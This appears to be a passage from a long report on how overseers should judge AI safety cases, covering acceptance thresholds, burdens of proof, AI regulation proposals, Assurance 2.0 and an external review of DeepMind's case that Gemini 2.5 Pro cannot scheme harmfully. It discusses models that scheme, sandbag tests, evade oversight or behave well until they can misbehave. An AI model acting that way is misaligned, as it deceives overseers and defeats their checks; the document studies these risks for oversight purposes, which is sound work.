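Few checks of AI systems are conclusive. Suppose a check catches a share c of unsafe systems and wrongly fails a share f of safe ones. If the system is safe, waiting for the check loses D to delay if the system passes and all of B if it fails, for an average loss of K = (1 − f)D + fB. The check prevents only a share c of the loss L from unsafe systems, so accepting now beats waiting when p, the probability that the system is unsafe, is below K/(K + cL).

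An imperfect check also brings back the option of refusing outright, since even a system that passes may be too risky to release. With the same illustrative numbers, the best choices are these:

| Check available | Accept now if p is | Wait for the check if p is | Refuse if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | below 0.05% | above 0.05% | never |
| Catches 80% of unsafe systems, fails 10% of safe ones | below 0.18% | 0.18% to 4.1% | above 4.1% |
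| Catches 10% of unsafe systems, fails no safe ones | below 0.50% | 0.50% to 1.04% | above 1.04% |

A weaker check makes waiting less useful, so both accepting now and refusing become easier to justify. If p, the probability that the system is unsafe, is 2%, an overseer should wait for a check that catches 80% of unsafe systems. If the only available check catches 10%, the overseer should refuse, because p would still be about 1.8% after a pass. A test that the coding assistant can probably recognise may be about that weak. The lack of a better test therefore supports early acceptance only when p is already low.

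Under this arithmetic, a developer would also benefit from never building a good check. To avoid this, an overseer can calculate the threshold using the best check the developer could reasonably have prepared, and exclude from D any delay the developer caused.

### Standards from courts and engineering

Courts have long used standards of proof that reflect how bad different mistakes are. In most civil cases in Britain and the United States, a claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. This makes sense if wrongly finding for one side is about as bad as wrongly finding for the other. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is considered much worse than acquitting a guilty one. In some cases, American courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence".

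Judges usually avoid turning these phrases into percentages. But the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

Even "safe beyond reasonable doubt" would be a lenient standard for AI. On Blackstone's ratio, an overseer could accept a system with a 9% chance of being unsafe. When L is 100 times B, the overseer needs about 99% confidence just to prefer acceptance to refusal. A court also normally has to reach a verdict at the end of the trial, so its standards are closer to the threshold at which accepting beats refusing than to the one at which accepting beats waiting.

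The British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP, deals better with waiting, because it requires each further precaution, including another check, unless the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" meant ten times, an overseer could skip the conclusive check only when p was below D/(D + 10L), or about 0.005%, a tenth of the earlier figure. Ten is only an example, but any factor above one would require more caution.

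ALARP also usually comes with fixed limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk where reasonably practicable. The limits are failure rates, like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, so an overseer can't use them directly as values of p.

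The nuclear rule's upper limit on risk applies however much electricity the plant would produce. Under the formula B/(B + L), a large enough B can justify almost any risk, which is hard to defend when customers get the benefits and strangers bear the losses. An overseer could set a maximum risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and use the formula only for risks below it.

### The EU's rules for accepting risk

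The European Union requires the developer to set the limits. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to companies that sign it and whose models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies may continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

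To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company divides it into measurable tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers and why this method is sound. It can use other criteria for some risks that don't suit tiers. If a risk is unacceptable, or looks likely to become so soon, the company has to add protections and assess the model again before it proceeds. It may also have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on sale.

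The company must also leave a safety margin because tests may be weak, the model may later improve and users may get around safeguards. For example, if a tier began when the coding assistant broke into 10% of defended networks, the company might place the assistant in that tier at 5%. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies often leave out such margins when they apply their own thresholds.

Each risk must be acceptable, and so must the combined risk. Suppose a model has three independent dangers, each with a 0.4% chance of causing the same loss. Each is below the illustrative 1% threshold, but the chance that at least one causes the loss is about 1.2%. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' frameworks mostly don't combine risks or don't explain how they do it. Combining risks is also harder when the harms differ in kind, such as economic loss and discrimination.

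The code gives no maximum probability. A signatory must estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, but can use words such as "unlikely" and "high". "Unlikely" could describe a p of 10% or 0.01%, which would call for opposite decisions in the example above. Because the tiers depend on capabilities, they may also miss differences in who uses the model and what protections potential victims have.

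The code requires the company to justify its decision to proceed in a report to the AI Office, which must also describe the safety margins and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can let the company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the company promptly sends its reasons for proceeding. A model may then reach the market before the Office has most of the evidence.

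The code also refers to the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. But on that basis, companies are only expected to consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, not to refuse a model whose probability of being safe they can't estimate.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose the evidence leaves p at 5%. A developer that must show p is below 1% fails, and its model stays off the market. If the government must instead show that the model is more likely than not to be unsafe, the developer can go ahead, even though going ahead has an average value of −405 with the illustrative numbers. When p is between 1% and 50%, the outcome depends entirely on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle the question.

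A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of the US Congress in October 2026 would put the burden mainly on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or badly hurting over 50 people or doing at least $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

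These details come from a copy that Politico obtained. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the bill represents the company's published proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals, so the wording may change.

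The published accounts don't specify how probable the harm would have to be, or what standard of proof the judge would use. A judge might find it more likely than not that a model has a 2% chance of causing a billion-dollar cyberattack. The government would then win only if a 2% chance counted as a sufficient risk. The word "imminent" may be an even greater obstacle. C's objection to the coding assistant is a reason to doubt the tests, but it doesn't show that an attack is close, so it would probably not be enough to stop a release.

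The proposals behind the bill would give a broader power to block models than the bill itself, if press accounts of it are complete. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency might act when a developer had not published the required reports, or when its outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. Possible remedies included stopping the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem. A developer could therefore be stopped because evidence was missing, even if nobody had shown that its model was dangerous.

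Anthropic also listed ways to keep the agency from overreaching. One was to let it act only on specific violations, such as an evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of risk. The draft bill would have outside evaluators report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

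There is a reasonable case for making the government prove its claims, because officials can misuse a power to stop a product and a developer may find it impossible to prove that nothing will go wrong. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. If the government had to persuade a judge, it would be harder for officials to block a model for political reasons.

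Making the government prove danger has a drawback, because the developer has most of the evidence and gains by not running tests that might reveal a danger. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to run those tests, although a hostile regulator could keep asking for more evidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July.

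The FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to review frontier developers. Its standard is "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of review. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still with a House committee in September, when one of its sponsors hoped for a hearing in November.

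Lawmakers could also divide the burden of proof as lawyers do, into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade. A developer might have to produce a safety case with specified tests and an outside review, or be refused automatically. Once it had done so, the regulator would have to give reasons for refusing. For systems that could cause very large losses, the developer should also have to persuade the regulator, because at a p of 5%, the expected losses from release already exceed the expected benefits if the evidence is inconclusive.

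### If the loss has no limit

Some people reject the calculation when a system might kill everyone. As L grows, both thresholds shrink towards zero. If L is infinite, an overseer should refuse any system with any chance of causing extinction. This would also rule out late acceptance, because no real check reduces p to exactly zero.

But waiting also carries some chance of extinction, for example from a careless rival or from a pandemic that the system would have helped to stop. If both choices have an infinite expected loss, the formula can't rank them. The overseer could choose whichever made extinction less likely, but would then have to ignore every other harm and benefit.

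Treating the loss as very large but finite avoids this problem and still requires great caution. Suppose a medical AI would save 600,000 lives a year, about 1% of the world's annual deaths, and that an unsafe version would kill all 8 billion people. Accepting it now would beat waiting a year for a conclusive check only if p were below about 1 in 13,000. Giving any weight to future generations would lower the threshold further. No existing test of a superintelligent system could support a probability that low, so in practice the overseer would have to refuse or wait.

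Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion without assuming an infinite loss. They argue that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods because it would very probably kill everyone. If p were 90%, refusal would be better whenever L was more than a ninth of B. Anyone who disagrees therefore has to argue about p, and can't just object that they give tiny probabilities too much weight.

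Their argument doesn't settle what to do about every AI system. If the coding assistant is no more capable than models that millions of people already use, refusing it would barely reduce the risk of extinction. But an overseer has to check whether this is true of each new model. Otherwise, a developer could repeat the same reassurance after each of many small improvements, until the latest model was much more dangerous than the first.

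### If nobody knows p

The panel often doesn't need to agree on a single value for p. Suppose its members can't agree whether p is 10% or 40%. Both figures are far above the 1% threshold, so if a full public release had the illustrative costs and benefits, the panel could refuse it without settling the disagreement. It needs a more precise estimate only when the plausible range includes the threshold.

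Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.01% to 2%. With the earlier values of B, D and L, the panel can ask how much worse each choice could turn out to be than the best choice it could have made:

| Choice | Shortfall if p is 0.01% | Shortfall if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept now | 0 | 195 |
| Refuse | 99 | 93 |
| Wait for a conclusive check | 4 | 0 |

The panel has no idea where in the range p lies, but waiting is never far from the best choice. Planners use a related method called robust decision-making for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most. Ziosi and colleagues mention it as a possibility for frontier AI but say such methods remain largely untested there. They also warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is deep or harms are hard to quantify. The values of B, D and L may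 be as uncertain as p, and a tenfold error in L changes the threshold about tenfold.

The decision can also depend on how the panel combines its members' estimates. If nine experts put p at 0.01% and the tenth puts it at 5%, the median is 0.01%, low enough to accept now, but the mean is about 0.5%, ten times the acceptable level. When the possible loss is very large, the mean is usually the better guide because it gives weight to the possibility that the tenth expert is right. But the mean also lets one person block a system by naming a high figure, so the panel should ask that person to describe how the harm would happen and what evidence would change the estimate.

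Some panels may prefer to use the highest plausible value of p. This protects people from overconfident experts, but someone can nearly always suggest a higher value, and the panel would then refuse every safety case. A panel that adopts this rule should decide in advance what makes a value plausible.

### If refusal helps a careless rival

So far we have given refusal a value of zero, which assumes that nothing bad happens when a careful developer holds back. But a less careful company might take that developer's customers and release something worse. If refusal causes an expected loss of R, accepting beats refusing when p is below (B + R)/(B + L).

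Suppose refusing the system would raise the chance of a rival causing a loss of 10,000 by half a percentage point. R would then be 50, and the threshold would rise from about 1% to 1.5%. But releasing the system can also push rivals to hurry. If release raised the chance of the same loss by half a point, R would be −50, and the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. An overseer can't assume that competition always favours acceptance, and shouldn't leave the estimate of R to a company that wants to release.

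This reasoning can also lead companies to release systems they would otherwise hold back. Two developers may each have a system with a p of 1.4%, which neither would release if it expected the other to wait. If each expects the other to release, both do, and there is about a 2.8% chance that at least one system is unsafe. Ziosi and colleagues describe a slower version, in which developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models, including their competitors'. If every release were 10% riskier than the last, the risk would be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

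Competition has already changed at least one company's policy. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped this promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy makes some sense if a pause by one company would only let others overtake it. But it makes Anthropic's caution depend on how fast its rivals move, and it lets Anthropic judge whether its own lead is significant. A close race is also when a company is most likely to cut corners, so the promise no longer applies when customers and the public most need it.

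Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to produce strong safety cases if progress is fast. He thought they probably could not both protect their models against the most capable state hackers and deal adequately with scheming within about four years. He also doubted that a company that could not make a safety case would slow down voluntarily. If he is right, a strict standard that companies apply to themselves may have little effect, especially on the least responsible ones.

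Companies do sometimes hold back while rivals are close behind, as OpenAI did when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did with its six-week delay in November. But a few weeks is much less than the years of work Greenblatt had in mind. His forecast is also about companies acting alone. A regulator that applied the same threshold to every developer in its market would remove much of R, because a careless company couldn't release what a careful one had held back. Governments would still need agreements with one another to deal with foreign developers.

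Until then, an overseer may sometimes have to accept a system mainly because the alternative is worse. In that case, the overseer's notice should give its estimate of R, so that a later developer can't treat a p of 1.5% as acceptable when no rival is waiting.

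## How can an overseer measure its doubt about the argument itself?

The thresholds for accepting, refusing or waiting all depend on p, the probability that the system is unsafe. Developers rarely give p in a safety case. They usually state how often the system would fail if their argument is right, and the overseer has to account for the chance that the argument is wrong. When the claimed risk is very small, that chance can affect p much more than the claimed risk does.

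### How doubt about the argument adds to the risk

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, combine the two in one formula. Suppose a developer claims that at most a fraction qL of uses will end in a serious accident. Let pL be the overseer's confidence that this claim is true, and let qH be the highest fraction the overseer thinks possible if it is false. The probability of an accident at the next use is then at most

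pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant claims that no more than 1 request in a million will lead to a break-in. The panel is 99% confident in the argument for this, and thinks that if the argument is wrong, the true figure is no worse than 1 in 100. The case where the argument is right adds about 1 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds up to 1 in 10,000. The safety case therefore supports an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what the company claimed, and 99% of that comes from doubt about the argument.

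The company could try to improve this result in several ways:

| What the company improves | Highest risk per request |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1 in 9,900 |
| The claimed risk, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 9,990 |
| Confidence in the claim, from 99% to 99.9% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| The worst risk if the claim is false, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |

Making the claim ten times stronger has almost no effect if the panel is no more confident in it. The company would do better to have the argument checked, or to add a safeguard that still works if the argument fails. Bishop and colleagues recommend fallback claims for this reason. If the panel were 90% confident that monitoring would keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim failed, the bound would fall to about 1 in 84,000.

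The bound averages two very different possibilities, so although it implies about 100 break-ins in a million requests, nobody should expect to see that number. There will be about one at most if the claim is true, and there could be 10,000 if it is false.

Experience can start to show which it is. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 100 would have only about a 2% chance of getting through 400 requests without a break-in. Bishop and colleagues describe a method that also allows for lower rates, which would take longer to show up. With that method, 400 requests without a break-in would reduce the panel's bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. In their example, an assessor who is 80% confident in a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free uses to get the bound down to 1 in 10,000. They call this slow, and it would be for an aircraft, but 200 customers might send an assistant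 1,000 requests in a morning.

Those requests count as evidence only if they could have revealed the fault. Most customers will never ask the assistant to break into anything, so thousands of ordinary requests may provide little evidence about how it would respond to dangerous ones. The method also assumes a constant failure rate, which would not be true of a model that behaved well until it had a good opportunity to misbehave.

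The formula's result is only as reliable as its three inputs. If the panel can't rule out that the system would fail at every use if the claim were false, qH is 1 and the bound rises to about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and by how much. Frontier AI has no such record, so the panel has to estimate pL by examining the argument closely.

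### The three stages of Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out the most developed method for this examination. The method has three stages: making a case for the system, searching for reasons to doubt that case, and judging the doubts that remain.

Every step from one claim to the next in the positive case is meant to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Making a step deductive usually requires writing down an assumption that had been left out. Suppose a company claims that it would take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack, because it needs one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The total is seven only if each activity starts as soon as the last one ends. Once that condition is written down as a "side-claim", a reviewer can ask whether it is true.

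Evidence can't guarantee a claim in this way, so the authors have to judge whether it is weighty enough to treat the claim as established. High confidence after a test isn't sufficient. If the test raised the panel's confidence in the assistant only from 90% to 91%, it contributed very little. Assurance 2.0 therefore compares confidence in a claim C before and after evidence E, using either the difference P(C|E) − P(C) or the logarithm of P(C|E)/P(C).

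A second piece of evidence raises confidence most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose the panel is 60% confident in the assistant after one clean set of tests. If it thinks a second set of the same kind has a 95% chance overall of being clean, a clean result can raise its confidence to at most 63%. If it thinks an examination of the model's internal activity has a 70% chance overall of finding nothing wrong, a clean result could raise its confidence to at most 86%.

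In the second stage, reviewers look for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the step from the evidence to the claim. C's objection that the assistant may have recognised the practice networks is undercutting. The team gathers evidence on each defeater until it can refute or confirm it. If the team confirms a defeater, it has to change the system or the argument. Until then, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim.

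Some safety engineers measure confidence by counting defeaters. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) describe a score written as x|y, where x is the number of defeaters resolved and y is the number found, so a case with eight of its ten defeaters resolved scores 8|10. The score is useful for tracking progress but measures doubt poorly, because a team that searched for an afternoon, found two defeaters and resolved both would have a perfect score.

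The third stage deals with residual doubts, those nobody could eliminate. Someone has to assess how likely each one is to matter and how much harm it could do, then either accept the risk or refuse the system. Only minor doubts should reach this stage, and the case has failed if a serious one remains.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a case that passes all three stages "indefeasible", meaning that the reviewers are confident "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". This judgement could be wrong, so an overseer that calls a case indefeasible should still put pL below 1.

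By this standard, the panel could not accept the claim that the assistant is unable to break into a defended network, because C's objection is serious and unanswered. It could accept a more modest claim, such as that a pilot with 200 logged customers has less than a 1% chance of causing more than a stated amount of damage. The argument for that claim would rest mainly on the logs and the power to cut off access, so C's objection would weaken it less. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to put a probability into the claim itself where they can, because whoever writes the safety case then has to argue for it.

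### What Barrett and colleagues could not quantify

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried Assurance 2.0 on AISI's cyberattack template, which the York researchers criticised for its missing argument. They filled in part of the argument themselves, including the seven-day shutdown claim. That claim rested on seven elements: three claims backed by evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays.

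They gave each of the seven elements an invented probability between 60% and 90% and combined these figures in two ways. Multiplying them, which assumes that they are independent, put confidence in the shutdown claim at about 17%. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives the lowest confidence consistent with the figures, which was zero because the doubts added up to 150%.

They then calculated that reaching a target of 95% would require a probability of about 99.3% for each of the seven elements. A complete safety case is much larger. If it had 70 elements, each would need about 99.93%, and nobody can honestly claim that much confidence in a forecast of what executives will do under pressure.

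These results partly reflect the arithmetic. Both methods treat every element as essential, so a team that breaks a vague step into five explicit ones may get a lower score for a better argument. Two independent lines of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence, but simple multiplication doesn't account for this. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the totals only to compare versions of a case or to find its weakest part, and Barrett and colleagues agree. Many safety engineers are more sceptical. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, and by Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 had a negative view of such calculations and one had a positive view.

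The individual probabilities were hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they prompted 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to answer as experts from various fields, compare their answers and revise them over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The researchers then used the panel to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be confirmed. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%, and the estimate for the eighth, that a model might scheme, was 19%.

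The method appeals to an outside reviewer mainly because it is easy to repeat. But 50 copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Seven quite different worries also received nearly the same probability, so the model may give about two-thirds to any objection that sounds plausible. Barrett and colleagues themselves expect human experts to do this work for now, perhaps with help from models.

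Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on detecting new kinds of attack after release. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the residual risk that this detection fails, but they would need to know something about the unknown attacks to do that. Barrett and colleagues found no way to estimate this risk, and suggested arguing that society could withstand and recover from such an attack. Assurance 2.0 also doesn't specify how weighty evidence must be, or how much confidence the most dangerous systems require. The overseer has to set both levels, and it can base the required confidence on the thresholds for accepting and waiting.

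### Reporting confidence to executives

An executive with an hour to decide can't read the whole case, but a single number would leave out most of what matters. Barrett and colleagues propose a one-page picture with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among experts and the calculated confidence. Agreement should be rated high only when people with different interests have examined the case, so approval from five teams inside the company would not be enough.

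In their example, the calculated confidence is low although the case is otherwise sound. They expect this to be common and think it would rightly prompt questions. If a summary left out the low rating because the method is pessimistic, the executive would be spared those questions but might miss something useful in the answers.

They also recommend stating the chance of failure, because people take more risks when told that a drug has a 90% chance of causing no side effects than when told that it has a 10% chance of causing some. Terms such as "unacceptable risk" need figures, such as the probability of losing more than a stated sum. The evaluator should include a signed statement with the picture, explaining which doubts they explored and what evidence would disprove the claim. The picture is only a proposal, and Barrett and colleagues say designers should test such visuals on the people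 who will use them, with somebody else judging the results.

### Google DeepMind's case and its review

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the few detailed safety cases for a real frontier model. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company. To do so, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human, to get past the people and systems watching it, and a basic awareness of its own situation. They tested for each ability with a set of tasks and concluded that the model lacked the abilities it would need.

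The argument is attractive because the model would be safe if it lacked either ability. If the panel were 90% confident that each was missing, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 99% confident that at least one was. But both judgements come from the same kind of test. A model that deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging) could make both sets of results wrong, so the panel's confidence might be little higher than 90%.

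A team of six led by Stephen Barrett examined the case with Assurance 2.0, each working about one day a week for three months. In their April 2026 report (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*), they praised DeepMind for arguing clearly, listing some of its own defeaters and publishing its tests. They also found many doubts that the case did not resolve.

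Some of the reviewers' doubts were about what the case meant. DeepMind claims in its diagram that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned, but says in the abstract only that such models are "almost certainly incapable" of scheming that causes severe harm. The paper does not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or intended it as research.

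The reviewers also doubted the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging companies. The reviewers cited two accidents that caused severe harm without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

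These examples refute the broad claim in the diagram, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, because neither accident was deliberate. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Still, the CrowdStrike accident shows how much harm one bad change can do after passing ordinary checks, and a misaligned model might need to get only one such change approved.

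The test results also gave DeepMind's argument less support than it needed. On a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, the reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The tests covered a narrow range, and DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. A deployed model might also have tools and a memory that the tested model lacked.

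The reviewers did not turn these judgements into probabilities, because the necessary figures would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two members who weighed the evidence found the exercise worthwhile because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. An overseer that wants a value for pL from such a review will have to choose a range itself, using the list of remaining doubts.

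Another doubt was that human oversight may work less well on a model than on an employee, because a model can produce more than anyone can read and its copies may all fail in the same way. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but during those months it would also be trying to improve its models' planning and awareness, since customers want both. The paper also lacked evidence about how DeepMind builds and manages its models, which the reviewers considered essential for a system that could do severe harm.

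The reviewers applied the standards of a deployment decision to a paper that may have been research, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe. DeepMind may have had evidence it did not publish. But an overseer could not have accepted the published case under Assurance 2.0, because serious defeaters remained. DeepMind had acknowledged some of them but had not estimated how much risk they left or explained why that risk was acceptable.

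The review took about four person-months, longer than many companies would want to wait. But the team noticed many of the problems in its first week with the case, and with closer contact it might have sent the case back immediately to ask for the missing definitions. An overseer with little time could also send a case back early. A short first reading, in which each reviewer lists doubts alone, may be enough to reject a weak case, though not to accept a strong one.

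### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Even a well-reviewed safety case is of limited use to an executive who does not understand it. A good safety case used to be evidence that at least its authors understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argued in August 2026 that this is becoming less true, because teams work under time pressure and can use AI to write documents that look coherent. They proposed adding two documents, one about the case and one about the person who relies on it.

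The Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is good enough for a given decision. It builds on an Assurance 2.0 case and assesses whether the argument is coherent, grounded in evidence, and consistent with knowledge from other fields. It also lists the case's "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but help people see what matters. One might be treating the practice networks as if they were real company networks. Its writers must show that each falsehood is true enough for the decision.

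Reviewers also check whether a safety case is coherent because someone left out awkward facts. If the pilot's safety case became much tidier after C's objection disappeared from it, they should ask what happened to the objection.

In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims, based on the first document, "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". They must understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why they are making it rather than a different one. For each, they should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it might need revising.

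Nobody can do all of this for every technical detail, so the statement separates what the decision-maker understands directly from what they take on trust, and gives their reasons for trusting it. It also lists what they don't understand, and for each item they ask whether the decision depends on it. Member A may not know how the logging software works, and may not need to. But if A would vote for the pilot because of a test of the model's internal activity that A can't explain, A should either find good grounds for relying on the people who ran the test or not vote for the pilot on that basis.

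This matters for pL because a person who can't say what would follow if a piece of evidence were wrong has little basis for a figure like 99%. One suggested exercise is to give the decision-maker a plausible but flawed piece of AI-written reasoning and see whether they spot the flaw. Another is to have them defend the case without AI assistance.

Four people, helped by two more experienced colleagues, tried the method for 12 weeks by playing roles at the fictional robotics company. They first found that the company could not rely on DeepMind's scheming case when buying a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, because the case depended on oversight inside Google, which customers don't get with the model. The reviewers also read the case as covering only harms above $1 billion, whereas the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team responded by adding controls and by changing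 the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing those controls.

The trial, which involved no real executive, showed that people can write these documents and that writing them can change a plan. Nobody took the tests the team designed to check the decision-maker's understanding, so we don't know whether the tests are practical or can distinguish someone who understands a case from someone who has prepared good answers. The team also had no evidence about how well the new controls worked, and did not reach the stage of judging residual risk and confidence.

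Large companies would also have to decide how far trust can extend. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify the chief executive's reliance on this chain. At a minimum, someone outside it should be able to question the engineers directly. Otherwise, if each person softened a doubt slightly, it could disappear before it reached the chief executive.

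### Leveson's criticism and the case against

All these methods begin with people trying to show that a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for this reason. People who set out to prove a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and explain away the rest, which is called confirmation bias. A longer and better-organised case may then just contain more of the evidence its writers were looking for. The official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found a similar fault in its safety case. Leveson wants analysts to start from the ways a system could cause harm and try to show that it is unsafe.

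Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists and try to counter it. Barrett and colleagues proposed in 2025 that whoever writes a safety case should first criticise it themselves, then give it to colleagues who did not work on it, and finally to outsiders whose job is to find faults. They compare this with a trial, where the defence and the prosecution are both biased but the court can learn from their disagreement. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system might launch a missile by accident.

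The comparison with a trial is only partly reassuring. Opposite biases balance only if both sides can make their case properly, but the DeepMind reviewers had one day a week and very limited contact with the company. Courts also have rules that make each side disclose evidence, and a judge who works for neither. If the developer chooses the challengers, pays them and decides what they may see, the overseer should give less weight to their lack of objections.

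An overseer can also require a case against the system. Each defeater in a list may look manageable on its own, but a counter-case combines them into an argument that the system should not proceed. Barrett and colleagues included three counter-cases in their review of DeepMind's safety case. They argued that the tests could not establish that the abilities were missing, that the case relied too heavily on human oversight, and that testing a product can't justify deployment without evidence about the organisation behind it. They also advise reviewers to form a view of the main risks before reading the developer's assessment, so that the developer's choice of topics doesn't limit theirs.

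A required counter-case could become a formality too. A developer might have a junior employee write a weak one, which the developer then refutes at length. To prevent this, the overseer should choose who writes the counter-case, give them the same evidence as the developer's team, and let them say publicly whether the developer answered their objections.

An overseer could also measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting some in a copy of a safety case. Suppose they find 8 of 10 planted errors, along with 12 genuine ones. If the genuine errors were equally hard to find, there would be about 15 in total, with three still hidden. Genuine errors are probably harder to find than planted ones, so the number still hidden is likely higher. The estimate still gives the overseer some basis for measuring its doubt about the argument. If the reviewers had found only 2 of the 10 planted errors,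 a report of no genuine errors would be weak evidence that the argument is sound.

None of this fully answers Leveson, because challengers can criticise the evidence they are given but usually can't create the evidence that a biased developer never looked for. If the company had tested the assistant only on well-defended networks, challengers could at best point out the omission, not show what the assistant would have done on less well-defended ones. The remedy is to involve challengers while the company is still planning its tests and let them choose some of them.

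## When may an overseer rely on what the developer says?

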